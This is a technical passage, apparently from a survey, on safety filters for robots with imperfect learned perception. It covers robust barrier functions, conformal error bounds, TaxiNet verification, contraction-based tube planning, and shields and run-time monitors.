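Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. The safe set limits its pitch angle and how fast that angle changes. In the first test, the sensor always reported a pitch angle 0.2 too low. Starting from the same state, the robot left the safe set under an ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust one.

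In the second test, a learned model estimated the robot's position and pitch angle from images taken by a fixed virtual camera. The researchers trained it on 800 images with deliberately noisy labels and again set e_max to 0.2. The ordinary filter failed and the robust one succeeded, but the largest error in the successful run was 0.201. This slightly exceeded e_max, so the theorem's assumption was false in that run and its guarantee didn't apply. The comparison also used only one run per filter, and the Lipschitz constants were estimated from the steepest slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can give values that are too low.

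Because of the ‖u‖ term, the filter solves a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program, and Dean and colleagues have not proved that its solution varies smoothly enough with the measurement for the theorem to apply. They have proved this for a relaxed version, but that version can violate the safety condition at a penalty. A follow-up paper, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021), combined the method with backup manoeuvres and tested it on a physical Segway with an onboard stereo camera.

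### Error bounds from data density

The filter is only as good as e_max. Dean and colleagues model the perception error at a state x as at most

Lr + σ/√N

where N is the number of training states within a distance r of x. The formula describes a simple learner that averages the labels of similar training images. Those images come from slightly different states, which contributes an error of up to Lr. The labels are also noisy, but the noise shrinks as the learner averages more of them.

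With L = 1, r = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, a state with 100 training neighbours has an error bound of 0.1. Lowering the bound to 0.06 takes 2,500 neighbours, and no amount of data lowers it to 0.05 unless r also shrinks. Engineers should therefore collect the most data around the states where the filter can tolerate the least error.

The proof shows that the error bound holds with high probability for one fixed measurement at a time, and Dean and colleagues note that extending it to a whole region is not trivial. The proof applies to the averaging learner, but the Segway experiment used kernel ridge regression, and its e_max of 0.2 is based on measured errors, not the density formula.

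The formula can fail badly on images unlike those in the training set, because it counts nearby states, not similar images. Suppose a robot has thousands of training images from one spot in a warehouse, all taken in daylight. At night, N is still in the thousands and the bound is still small, but the training set contains nothing like the current image. Strictly, the theory excludes this case by assuming that the state alone determines the image. The state would therefore have to include the lighting, and N would then be zero at night. It would also have to include rain, glare, dirt on the lens and anything else that changes the image, and nobody can list all of these in advance.

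### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives a bound from measured errors, without a Lipschitz constant or any assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose an engineer measures 99 perception errors on images not used in training. The next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest of these with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof assumes that the 99 errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only if it is among the five largest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%. If the 95th smallest error is 4 centimetres, the engineer can set e_max to 0.04 for that reading. In general, with n calibration errors and an allowed failure probability a, the bound is the kth smallest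 error, where k is (1 − a)(n + 1) rounded up.

The argument works for any perception system, though an inaccurate one will have a large bound. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. About one in 40 sets of 99 independent errors produces a bound that holds for less than 90% of later readings.

All of a robot's readings during a run have to be within the bound. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the engineer wants at most a 5% chance that any reading exceeds its bound. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step, so allowing 0.05% per step is enough. k is then 0.9995(n + 1) rounded up, which exceeds n unless there are at least 1,999 calibration errors. With exactly 1,999, the bound is the largest error in the set. The calibration errors for each step must also be exchangeable with the new error at that step, and errors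 from consecutive frames of a single video generally aren't exchangeable.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids both problems. The engineer records 99 complete runs, takes the largest error in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these maxima as the bound. If the runs are exchangeable, this bound holds for every error in the next run, however many steps it has, with probability at least 95%. Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. The method needs at least 19 runs for this guarantee, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest error in any of them.

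*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) applies whole-run calibration to model error, with a stricter formula that also protects against unlucky calibration sets. To cover 90% of future runs, with 95% confidence over the random draw of calibration runs, the formula takes the 198th smallest of 200 per-run maximum errors, whereas the ordinary formula would take the 181st.

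### When a new controller invalidates the calibration

The controller used for calibration usually differs from the one in the finished system. Suppose a careful human driver steers the vehicle during calibration and stays at least five metres from every wall. The engineer computes e_max from these runs and uses it to build a filter. The filtered controller steers the vehicle closer to the walls, where blank concrete fills the camera image and the perception errors are larger. The new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds. The problem is circular, because the controller depends on the bound, the bound depends on the errors, and the errors depend on where the controller steers the vehicle.

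Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an extreme example involving model error. A system starts with x between 0 and 1 and must keep x at 0 or above. The model predicts dx/dt = u, but the true dynamics are dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so every action moves x in the opposite direction from the prediction. During calibration, the controller always applies u = −0.3. The true x rises, every run is safe, and the largest model error is at most 1.34 in 90% of runs. The engineer then builds a barrier filter with 1.34 as its safety margin. With this margin, the filter chooses values of u between 0.84 and 1.34, which would raise x according to the model but actually lower it. Every run leaves the safe set within a second. The model error at the start of these runs is above 2.5, far outside the calibrated bound.

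*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when there are several agents, updating the safety margins changes both their controllers and the distributed algorithms they run, and either change can shift the distribution of errors.

One reply is to calibrate last, as in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), which fixes the final controller and then tests it on whole runs drawn from deployment conditions. If k of N independent runs fail, a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution describes the probability that a run is safe, which gives the same limits as the binomial bound for independent trials described earlier. The approach certifies safety directly, so it doesn't need a separate perception bound. But the certificate covers only that controller, so the tests must be repeated after any change.

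Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead update the controller in small steps and allow for the shift that each step can cause. Let r be the current margin and B the bound calibrated on runs of the current controller. The new margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ B + κ|r′ − r|

where κ limits how much the largest error in a run can change per unit of change in the margin. With r = 2, B = 2.35 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid new margin is 2.5. The extra 0.15 covers the errors that the new controller might add. If κ is below 1/3, the margins settle close to a value that matches its own errors, and more calibration data brings them closer.

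The experiment used a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and updated the margin over 20 rounds, with 200 calibration runs in each. The target was for the error to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. It did so in 66.8% of runs when calibrating only once, 87.2% when recalibrating without an allowance, and 99.8% with the full method. No run hit an obstacle with any of the three methods, because an error larger than the margin causes a collision only if it pushes the robot toward a nearby obstacle. The experiment therefore shows that the shift breaks the error bound, but not that this made the robot less safe.

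Proving a value for κ requires Lipschitz constants for the true system, the model and the controller, and this value grows exponentially with the length of the run. A proof for cameras would also need a limit on how fast the perception error changes from one state to the next.

A change in the surroundings is harder to deal with than a change of controller, because the engineer doesn't choose it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms among the things that may differ between training and deployment, and concludes that engineers cannot simply reuse the calibration data from training. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests robust conformal prediction for the gap between simulation and reality. This method assumes a limit on how far the distribution can shift and calibrates more strictly to compensate.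 For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, a bound calibrated at 98% still holds with a probability of at least 95%. The 3-point limit is hard to justify, since daylight images, for instance, don't show how the network will perform at night.

### TaxiNet and the image generator

Another approach replaces the camera with a mathematical model, so that the reachability tools described earlier can analyse the whole loop. The standard test case is TaxiNet, a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft. It uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline (the crosstrack error) and how far it points away from the runway's direction (the heading error). A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) searched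 for failures and found sequences of image disturbances that steered the aircraft off the taxiway.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) wanted to prove safety, but nobody can write down which pixel patterns are pictures of a runway. They therefore trained a second network, a generator, to produce runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Connecting the generator's output to TaxiNet's input gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

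Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network could produce for any values of the two extra numbers. The method then found every cell the aircraft could reach in the next step and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The simulated runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. An aircraft that starts anywhere on it with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, and Katz and colleagues think the aircraft would probably leave the runway from there.

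The proof allows a different generated image at every step, in the worst possible order, so it needs no assumption about how perception errors are distributed. But it covers only images that the generator can produce. To measure how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each of the 10,000 training images to the nearest generated image. Most distances were small, but they were not zero, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the training images. The verifier could cover them by also allowing for small pixel changes around each generated image, but Katz and colleagues leave that to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 after the first verification results, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the range.

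Katz and colleagues took all their training images from a flight simulator, along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that they made the problem tractable by shrinking the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale and replacing the original generator with a smaller network.

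### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

Instead of generating images, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) counts how often TaxiNet confuses one state with another. The analysis divides the aircraft's position into five classes across the taxiway. These are the results for 11,108 images:

| True position | Images | Correct | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
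| Far to one side | 398 | 25.4% | Centre (38.2%) |
| Near that side | 2,693 | 36.8% | Centre (62.7%) |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84.2% | Near the other side (14.8%) |
| Near the other side | 3,304 | 65.8% | Centre (33.9%) |
| Far to the other side | 629 | 35.6% | Near the same side (40.4%) |

The network's overall accuracy is 62.4%, but it is most accurate when the aircraft is in the centre and least accurate when the aircraft is far to one side and most needs correcting. A run-time check that rejects some images accepted 9,125. Even among these, the network correctly classified only 30.3% of the images from the first row.

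With such a table, an engineer can model the camera and network as a random draw. For example, if the aircraft is far to one side, the network outputs "centre" with a probability of 38.2%. The resulting model is finite, so a probabilistic model checker can compute the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This works for a network of any size and for full-resolution images.

The model's weak point is that it draws each step's error independently. Real errors tend to persist, because consecutive images look alike and a shadow that misleads the network once will probably mislead it again. This matters because five wrong reports in a row are far more dangerous than one. Under the model, the chance of reporting "centre" five times in a row is 0.8%, but it would be 38.2% if the error depended entirely on a shadow that stays in view.

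The table is valid only for conditions like those in which the images were collected. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore uses separate tables for different conditions. For an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the bright-light table has 964 correct answers and 44 that gave one particular wrong heading. In the dark, 499 answers were correct and 621 gave that wrong heading, so the most common answer was wrong.

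The method then checks for a probabilistic version of forward invariance. The engineer picks a limit on the chance of failure in the next step, which must hold in every condition. A solver checks whether every distribution of states that satisfies this limit still satisfies it one step later, given that no failure has occurred. If so, the limit holds at every step, even if the light keeps changing. If not, the engineer tries a higher limit. The proof covers any mixture of the conditions that have a table, but not conditions that were never measured.

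### Acting on a set of possible states

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Conformal calibration makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. A shield lists the actions permitted in each state and allows only those permitted in every state of the set. If an aircraft might be at either edge of a taxiway, for instance, the shield may allow it to go straight but not to turn.

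The test used a small simulated robot that stands in for a taxiing aircraft, with 5,500 images and 15 combinations of position and heading. A model checker computed the results for runs of up to 30 steps. The robot generally failed less often than with an ordinary shield, which trusts a single estimate. But sets that are more likely to contain the true state must be larger, and sometimes no single action is permitted in every state in a set. The robot is then stuck and has to stop or call for help. With sets that contain the true state 95% of the time, it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed even less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

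These probabilities apply to one image at a time. Over 30 images, the 99.5% sets could miss the true state at least once in up to 15% of runs, and the union bound gives no guarantee for the 95% sets. The model checker also used a table of errors, so it treated the errors at successive steps as separate draws.

Scarbro and colleagues have not proved their intended safety guarantee, even for a single step. They calibrated on images taken with the robot placed at random on the taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some states much more often than others. They propose collecting new images with the shielded robot, recalibrating, and repeating, but have not yet tested whether this would establish the guarantee.

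## Combining the three error bounds

A system can fail even when every part stays within its own error bound, because the parts affect one another. A wrong reading changes the action, which changes the state and therefore the next reading. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that engineers commonly design the controller first, assuming that the state estimate is correct or eventually will be. Its own safety condition also starts from a controller that would be safe with perfect perception.

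In the vehicle example, the vehicle can get too close to the wall even when every component meets its specification. The discrete-time filter with g = 0.5 is provably safe if its readings and model are exact. Suppose the sensor is accurate to 0.05 metres, the model to 0.01 metres per step and the speed to 0.1 metres per second. The vehicle is 1.15 metres from the wall, but the sensor reads 1.2, so the filter allows 1.0 metres per second. If the other two errors are also at their worst, the vehicle moves 0.12 metres, to 1.03. The sensor now reads 1.08, the filter allows 0.4 metres per second, and the vehicle ends the next step at 0.97 metres, closer than the 1-metre limit. If the errors persist and the vehicle keeps moving at the speed the filter sets, reversing when required, it settles at 0.91 metres.

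### One condition for all three errors

The filter needs a condition that holds for every allowed combination of errors. Substituting the vehicle's rule of motion into h(next) ≥ 0.5h(now) and solving for the command gives

u ≤ 5(x − 1) − c − 10w

The filter has only the reading x̂, so it must assume the worst value of each error:

u ≤ 5(x̂ − 1 − 0.05) − 0.1 − 0.1

At a reading of 1.2 metres, the permitted speed falls from 1.0 to 0.55 metres per second. Perception error accounts for 0.25 metres per second of the reduction, and model error and controller error account for 0.10 each.

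The new condition simplifies to u ≤ 5(x̂ − 1.09), which is the ordinary filter with its boundary moved 9 centimetres away from the wall. When the estimated margin x̂ − 1 is below 0.09, the permitted speed is negative, so no command satisfies the condition if the vehicle cannot reverse. Stopping is not enough, because model and controller error can still carry the vehicle 2 centimetres closer to the wall in each step.

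If the vehicle can reverse at 0.7 metres per second, it always has a permitted command and never leaves the safe set. As long as the true distance is at least 1 metre, the reading is at least 0.95, and at a reading of 0.95 the condition requires u ≤ −0.7. A filter that also used the fact that the vehicle has not yet left the safe set would need only 0.2 metres per second, because that fact rules out distances below 1 metre.

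For other values of g, the boundary moves by 0.05 + 0.02/g metres. A larger g reduces the 0.02/g term, which comes from model and controller error, but does not affect the 0.05 metres from sensor error.

### Contraction

The filter checks one step at a time. To plan a whole manoeuvre, an engineer needs to know how far the errors could carry the system from its planned path. Contraction theory can provide such a bound. A controller is contracting if any two trajectories under it approach each other exponentially. At a rate of 2 per second, for example, the gap between them halves about every 0.35 seconds. If a disturbance pushes them apart at a rate of up to w, the distance D between them satisfies

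dD/dt ≤ −λD + w

where λ is the contraction rate. Over time, the bound on D approaches w/λ, where the push and the pull balance.

D is often a weighted distance rather than the ordinary one. A car to the left of its path has to turn before it can move back, so its heading error grows while its position error shrinks. Designers therefore look for a way of weighting the errors in different state variables, called a metric, that makes the total distance always shrink.

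Suppose the vehicle follows a planned approach to the wall. Its controller adds to the planned speed twice the difference between the measured and planned distances. If D is the difference between the true and planned distances, then

dD/dt ≤ −2D + 2|e| + 0.2

The 0.2 metres per second combines the controller error with a model error of 0.01 metres every tenth of a second. With a perception error of at most 0.05 metres, the bound on D settles at 0.15 metres.

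Suppose the sensor achieves this accuracy only on the planned path, and its error can grow by 0.5 metres for every metre the vehicle is from that path. Half of the controller's pull is then lost, and the bound on D doubles to 0.3 metres. If the error can grow by a full metre per metre, the pull disappears and D has no bound. Even then, the controller would pass a test with perfect readings, as would the sensor if tested only on the planned path.

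An observer, the component that estimates the state from successive measurements, can also be contracting, meaning that its estimate converges to the true state. Accurate measurements do not ensure this. *Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* (2026) examined seven cases with accurate measurements from real images, and in all of them the computed contraction factor was above one, so an update could make an existing error larger. In a simpler simulation with one state variable, the paper's correction kept the factor below 0.45, and all 5,000 trajectories stayed within the predicted error bound.

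### From camera images to a safe tube

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, use contraction to plan for robots that steer by camera. They object to certifying perception, planning and control separately, because this ignores how errors propagate from one to the next. Their system has four parts:

1. A neural network estimates the part of the state that a single image can show. For a car, this is its position and heading but not its speed. (The measurement-robust barriers described earlier need a measurement that determines the whole state.)
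2. An observer estimates the rest. It simulates the known dynamics and continually adjusts its estimate towards the network's output. If the car keeps appearing farther ahead than expected, the observer raises its estimate of the speed.
3. A feedback controller applies the smallest correction that makes the estimated state contract towards the plan.
4. A planner searches for a path on which the errors cannot cause a collision.

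Let D_plan be the distance between the true and planned states, and D_est the distance between the true and estimated states, each measured in its own metric. The analysis bounds them together:

dD_plan/dt ≤ −λ_plan D_plan + L D_est + aW

dD_est/dt ≤ −λ_est D_est + bW + k(MN + ε)

W bounds the disturbances to the motion, N bounds the sensor noise and ε bounds the network's error. M is the network's Lipschitz constant. The constants a, b and k come from the metrics and the observer's gain. L measures how much a wrong estimate can weaken the controller and links the two inequalities.

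The choice of L affects how wide the bounds are. Chou and colleagues compare the applied action with the nearest action that makes the system contract at the required rate from the true state, rather than with the action the controller would have chosen had it known that state. They do this because many actions make the system contract, and a wrong estimate may still lead to one of them. If the applied action contracts the system at the required rate, the difference is zero, even if the estimate was wrong.

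The error bound ε can be chosen in three ways. The first is a single bound for the whole trusted domain, which is loose if the error is large in only a few places. The second is a Lipschitz bound that grows with distance from the training data and with how far the robot might be from its plan. The third takes the largest training error near the planned path and adds a fixed allowance for gaps in the data.

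The second choice adds a term sD_plan to the second inequality, so that poor tracking also worsens the estimate. Over long plans, the two distances then stay bounded only if Ls < λ_plan λ_est, which means the errors must increase each other less strongly than the controller and observer together reduce them. None of the paper's experiments had both linking terms. The car's third-type bound could still grow with a wider tube, because the tube might then include training points with larger errors.

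For the car, a separate analysis of the controller would miss most of the disturbance's contribution to the bound on D_plan. The contraction rates are 2.5 for the controller and 0.6 for the observer, L is 3.28 and W is 0.05. In the long run, the disturbance adds 0.02 to the bound directly and about 0.25 through its effect on the estimate, before counting any perception error or sensor noise.

Like the planner of Knuth and colleagues, this one grows a tree of possible paths. It extends the tree by trying random controls. For each new piece of path, it integrates the two inequalities to get a tube that must contain the true state and a wider one that must contain the estimate. It keeps the piece only if the first tube avoids all obstacles and both tubes stay where the error bounds and contraction rates are valid. It returns a plan once the first tube fits inside the goal region.

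### Car, quadrotor and robot arm

Chou and colleagues tested the method in simulation. The car had a front-facing camera that also measured depth, and it drove past five obstacles whose positions changed between trials. The quadrotor flew in a vertical plane using an ordinary colour camera. The arm held a rubber duck and had to estimate each of the duck's three orientation angles to within 0.1 radians.

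They compared the full method with two simpler planners, one that ignored the trusted domain and one that computed its tube as if the state estimate were perfect. The table shows how many runs left their computed tubes:

| System | Runs | Full method | Ignoring the trusted domain: tracking tube | Ignoring the trusted domain: estimation tube | Assuming perfect estimates: tracking tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
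| Car | 150 | 0 | 90 | 101 | 60 |
| Quadrotor | 150 | 0 | 61 | 76 | 142 |
| Robot arm | 100 | 0 | 0 | 44 | Not tested |

Leaving a tube invalidates the guarantee but does not always cause a crash. The paper shows example crashes for both simpler planners with the car and the quadrotor, but does not give a crash rate. In one crash, the plan took the car outside the training region, the perception error rose, and the bad estimate destabilised the controller.

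With the full method, the car's final distance from its plan averaged 17.5% of the initial distance, and its final estimation error averaged 3.2% of the initial error. For the quadrotor, these averages were 15.1% and 2.9%. Planning took an average of 2.5 minutes for the car and 6 minutes for the quadrotor, so the robots could not replan quickly if an obstacle moved.

The arm met the accuracy requirement in all 100 runs. When it stayed still and watched the duck for the same time, it succeeded in only 7. A robot can therefore reduce its perception error by choosing where to move, which an analysis of the network alone would not reveal. The planner that ignored the trusted domain succeeded in 79 runs. In one failure, it moved the duck out of the camera's view.

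### What the proof takes as known

The proof assumes the engineer knows the equations of motion, the limits on disturbances and sensor noise, and how far the initial state can be from both the plan and the estimate. The engineer must also know which state variables a single image reveals. The method therefore treats model error as a bounded disturbance to a known model. For the car, this disturbance acts only on the turning rate and acceleration. It can cover errors in carrying out commands, but not the car sliding sideways.

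The car's network also needed the obstacle positions as input with each image. Its 250,000 training images were free of noise and labelled with the true state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard on a real street. Chou and colleagues leave real images, noisy training data and unknown obstacle positions to future work.

### How failure probabilities and worst cases add up

The remaining constants come from data, and the guarantee holds only if all of them are valid. Chou and colleagues estimate them with extreme value theory, as Knuth and colleagues do. The car's bound uses four such constants. If each is valid with probability 97.5%, all four are valid with probability at least 90%. This rises to 90.4% if the engineer splits the validation data so that the estimates are independent.

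This probability is over the data, not over runs. A perception bound from conformal prediction might add a 5% chance of failure in each run, so the overall chance that the constants are valid and the next run stays within the perception bound would be at least 85%.

Adding worst cases also makes the system more cautious than it may need to be. In the vehicle example, the filter subtracts 0.45 metres per second to allow for all three errors reaching their limits in the same direction. If the errors were instead independent and normally distributed, with each limit at three standard deviations, their combined effect at three standard deviations would be about 0.29 metres per second. The filter could then allow 0.71 metres per second instead of 0.55, but at 0.71 the safety condition would fail about once every 740 steps, or every 74 seconds. Independence is also a risky assumption, because a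 wet floor can make the wheels slip and create reflections that cause camera errors at the same time.

This caution widens the planner's tubes. If no tube fits between the obstacles, the search never returns a plan, even though the robot might have passed safely. Chou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest treating disturbances as random. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for perception errors, using the error tables described earlier. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) keeps the reachable sets but lets the perception bound vary with the state, so poor perception in one region doesn't loosen the bound everywhere else.

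### Planning the path and the feedback together

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-authored by Chou, chooses the path and the feedback controller together. For each step, it adds up the largest effects that all earlier model and perception errors could have, given the feedback, and requires the plan to keep at least that far from every constraint. The optimiser can then choose a longer route where the camera sees better, because smaller perception errors make the tube narrower. The method still assumes known dynamics.

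They simulated 750 runs for each of four systems. In a car park with a large visual obstruction, the car violated a constraint in 1.6% of runs when the planner chose the path and feedback together. The rate was 6.5% for a planner that assumed perfect observations and added its tubes afterwards, and 55.9% for one that sought better views but kept no safety margin. With a quadrotor and a humanoid robot, the first two planners had no violations, so choosing the path and feedback together brought no measured safety benefit for those systems.

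The car failed in 12 runs (1.6%). A valid guarantee would allow no failures, so at least one assumption must have been violated. The perception bound held for 99% of randomly sampled test states, but if the misses were independent, about 26% of 30-step runs would contain at least one. The implementation also leaves out the error from approximating the dynamics as linear around the plan. Leeman and colleagues justify this by saying that the tubes still achieved 100% constraint satisfaction, but the car's results contradict that claim.

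They also tested the method on a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot that crossed an office using an onboard camera. They trained its perception on 1,096 images taken in varying light. The robot stayed inside its tube and avoided the furniture in all three runs. This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but three successes give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 63%. Computing the TurtleBot's plan took about six seconds. Planning 0.6 seconds of a backflip took more than three hours for the humanoid, which had 59 state variables and used no camera.

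### Learning the state and dynamics from images

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), which Chou also co-authored, drops the assumptions of known dynamics and a known state. One network compresses recent images into a list of numbers called a latent state, and a second predicts how an action will change it. A third network classifies latent states as safe or unsafe. The planner builds a tube in the latent space, using conformal prediction to bound the second network's errors. For a plan of T steps and a total failure probability δ, it allows each step a failure probability of δ/T.

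Under the theorem, the latent state stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ. This does not guarantee that the robot avoids harm, because the third network may classify a harmful state as safe. Nath and colleagues calibrate that network on a separate set of unsafe images, but the calibration applies only to images like those in the set, and the planner may steer towards states that the network misclassifies. The theorem also assumes that prediction errors during a planned run are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and a new controller can invalidate this assumption. Its disturbance set has no separate term for the error from linearizing the learned dynamics around the plan.

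In simulation, the tubes made a large difference in two of three tasks. The table shows the share of runs that respected the safety constraint:

| Task | With tubes | With constraints but no tubes | With no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm with an angle limit | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Moving a cube below a height limit | 94.3% | 30.6% | 0% |
| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69.4% | 54.3% |

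In the same comparison, a filter that used a learned approximation of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability was safe in only 37.1% of the rope runs, a lower rate than with no constraints. The evaluation covered only 35 start and goal conditions per task, so even a perfect score gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 8%. Nath and colleagues also had two physical robot arms stretch and move a rope using camera images, but that experiment used the planner without tubes or safety constraints.

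## Shields and worst-case probabilities for finite sets of actions

Some agents choose from a list of actions instead of a continuous range. A thermostat turns the heating on or off, and a file-editing agent reads, writes, deletes or stops. A safety filter for such an agent can test each action against the barrier condition and keep the ones that pass.

Suppose the vehicle can drive only at 0, 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second, and its sensor reads 1.2 metres. As before, the filter's limit at this reading is 1.0 if there are no errors and 0.55 if it allows for all three errors. The filter accepts 0, 0.5 and 1.0 in the first case and only 0 and 0.5 in the second. At a reading of 1.05 metres, the limit that allows for the errors is −0.2, so the filter rejects all four speeds, including 0.

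The list must therefore include an action that is always safe, which for this vehicle could be reversing at 0.7 metres per second. Backup controllers serve the same purpose for the robots in Singletary's *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (2022).

If the number of states is also finite, a program can compute the largest safe set directly, without a barrier function, and store the permitted actions for each state. This kind of safety filter is called a shield.

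### From supervisory control to shields

Shields come from research on factories and communication networks. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) studied systems that change through separate events, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. A supervisor monitors these events and can disable controllable ones, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown.

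A set of event sequences is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it, which is a form of invariance. If the sequences the designer wants to allow are not controllable, they always contain a largest controllable set, possibly empty, which gives the least restrictive supervisor. Wonham and Ramadge showed in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* that a program can find this set in a finite number of rounds for finite-state systems.

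Their 1989 survey illustrates this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms (Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*). The supervisor can shut every door except one, which lets the cat move between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms. Having the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3 is safe in itself, but the supervisor has to prevent this arrangement because it can't stop the cat from entering room 3. The least restrictive solution locks the mouse in its starting room once the cat has left its own, and locks the cat in its starting room once the mouse has left its own.

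Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, which might otherwise have to cause harm in order to learn to avoid it. The designer provides a safety rule and an abstraction, a finite model that includes everything the real environment could do and perhaps more. The algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment:

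1. Start with all states that are not harmful in themselves.
2. In each remaining state, delete every action that could lead to a removed or harmful state.
3. Remove every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Each round removes something or ends the process, so the algorithm finishes. Every surviving state has at least one action whose possible outcomes are all surviving states. An agent that starts in a surviving state and follows the shield therefore never reaches harm and never runs out of permitted actions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines safe states in the same way, as those from which some strategy avoids harm whatever the environment does. The shield also blocks no action unnecessarily, because after any deleted action the environment in the model could force a violation.

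Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw up to 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm first removes states with 98 litres or more in which the valve has to stay open for another second, then those with 96 litres or more and two seconds to go. The finished shield therefore stops the valve from opening at 94 litres or more, when an overflow could happen within three seconds. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

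They also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. At each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. That distance leaves plenty of room, because the sharpest possible right-angle turn takes 12 steps and about 23 pixels of forward motion. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

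A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Replacement also works on an agent that has already been trained. Some forbidden actions, such as deleting a file, have no obvious "nearest" safe substitute, so the agent can rank several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected choices found the best route. However, an agent trained without these penalties has no reason to stop choosing harmful actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

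All of this depends on the abstraction being accurate. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, a valve opened at 93 litres might let in 9 litres and flood the room. The algorithm does not guard against such events, because it counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state.

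### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor, however good its model. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that see only the steps a program has taken so far and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, in a technical sense of the term: a rule is a safety property if every violation becomes definite after finitely many steps. Here are some examples, most of them adapted from his paper:

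| Rule | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send no messages after reading a file | Yes | The monitor sees the forbidden step when the program attempts it |
| After payment, do nothing except provide the service | Yes | The monitor can block every other step |
| Every customer who pays eventually gets the service | No | The service could always still come later |
| Nobody can infer a secret from the output | No | It depends on what the program would have output in other runs |
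| Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file | No | The monitor cannot stop time |
| Nobody waits more than ten program steps for a file | Yes | The monitor can stop the program in time |

In Schneider's setting, a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but not every safety property can be enforced. The ten-second rule is a safety property, yet a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot control the passage of time, just as it cannot control the cat walking through the open door. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's setting to overcome several of its limitations. Monitors that can hold back or insert actions can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties, for example by holding back a payment until the seller has delivered.

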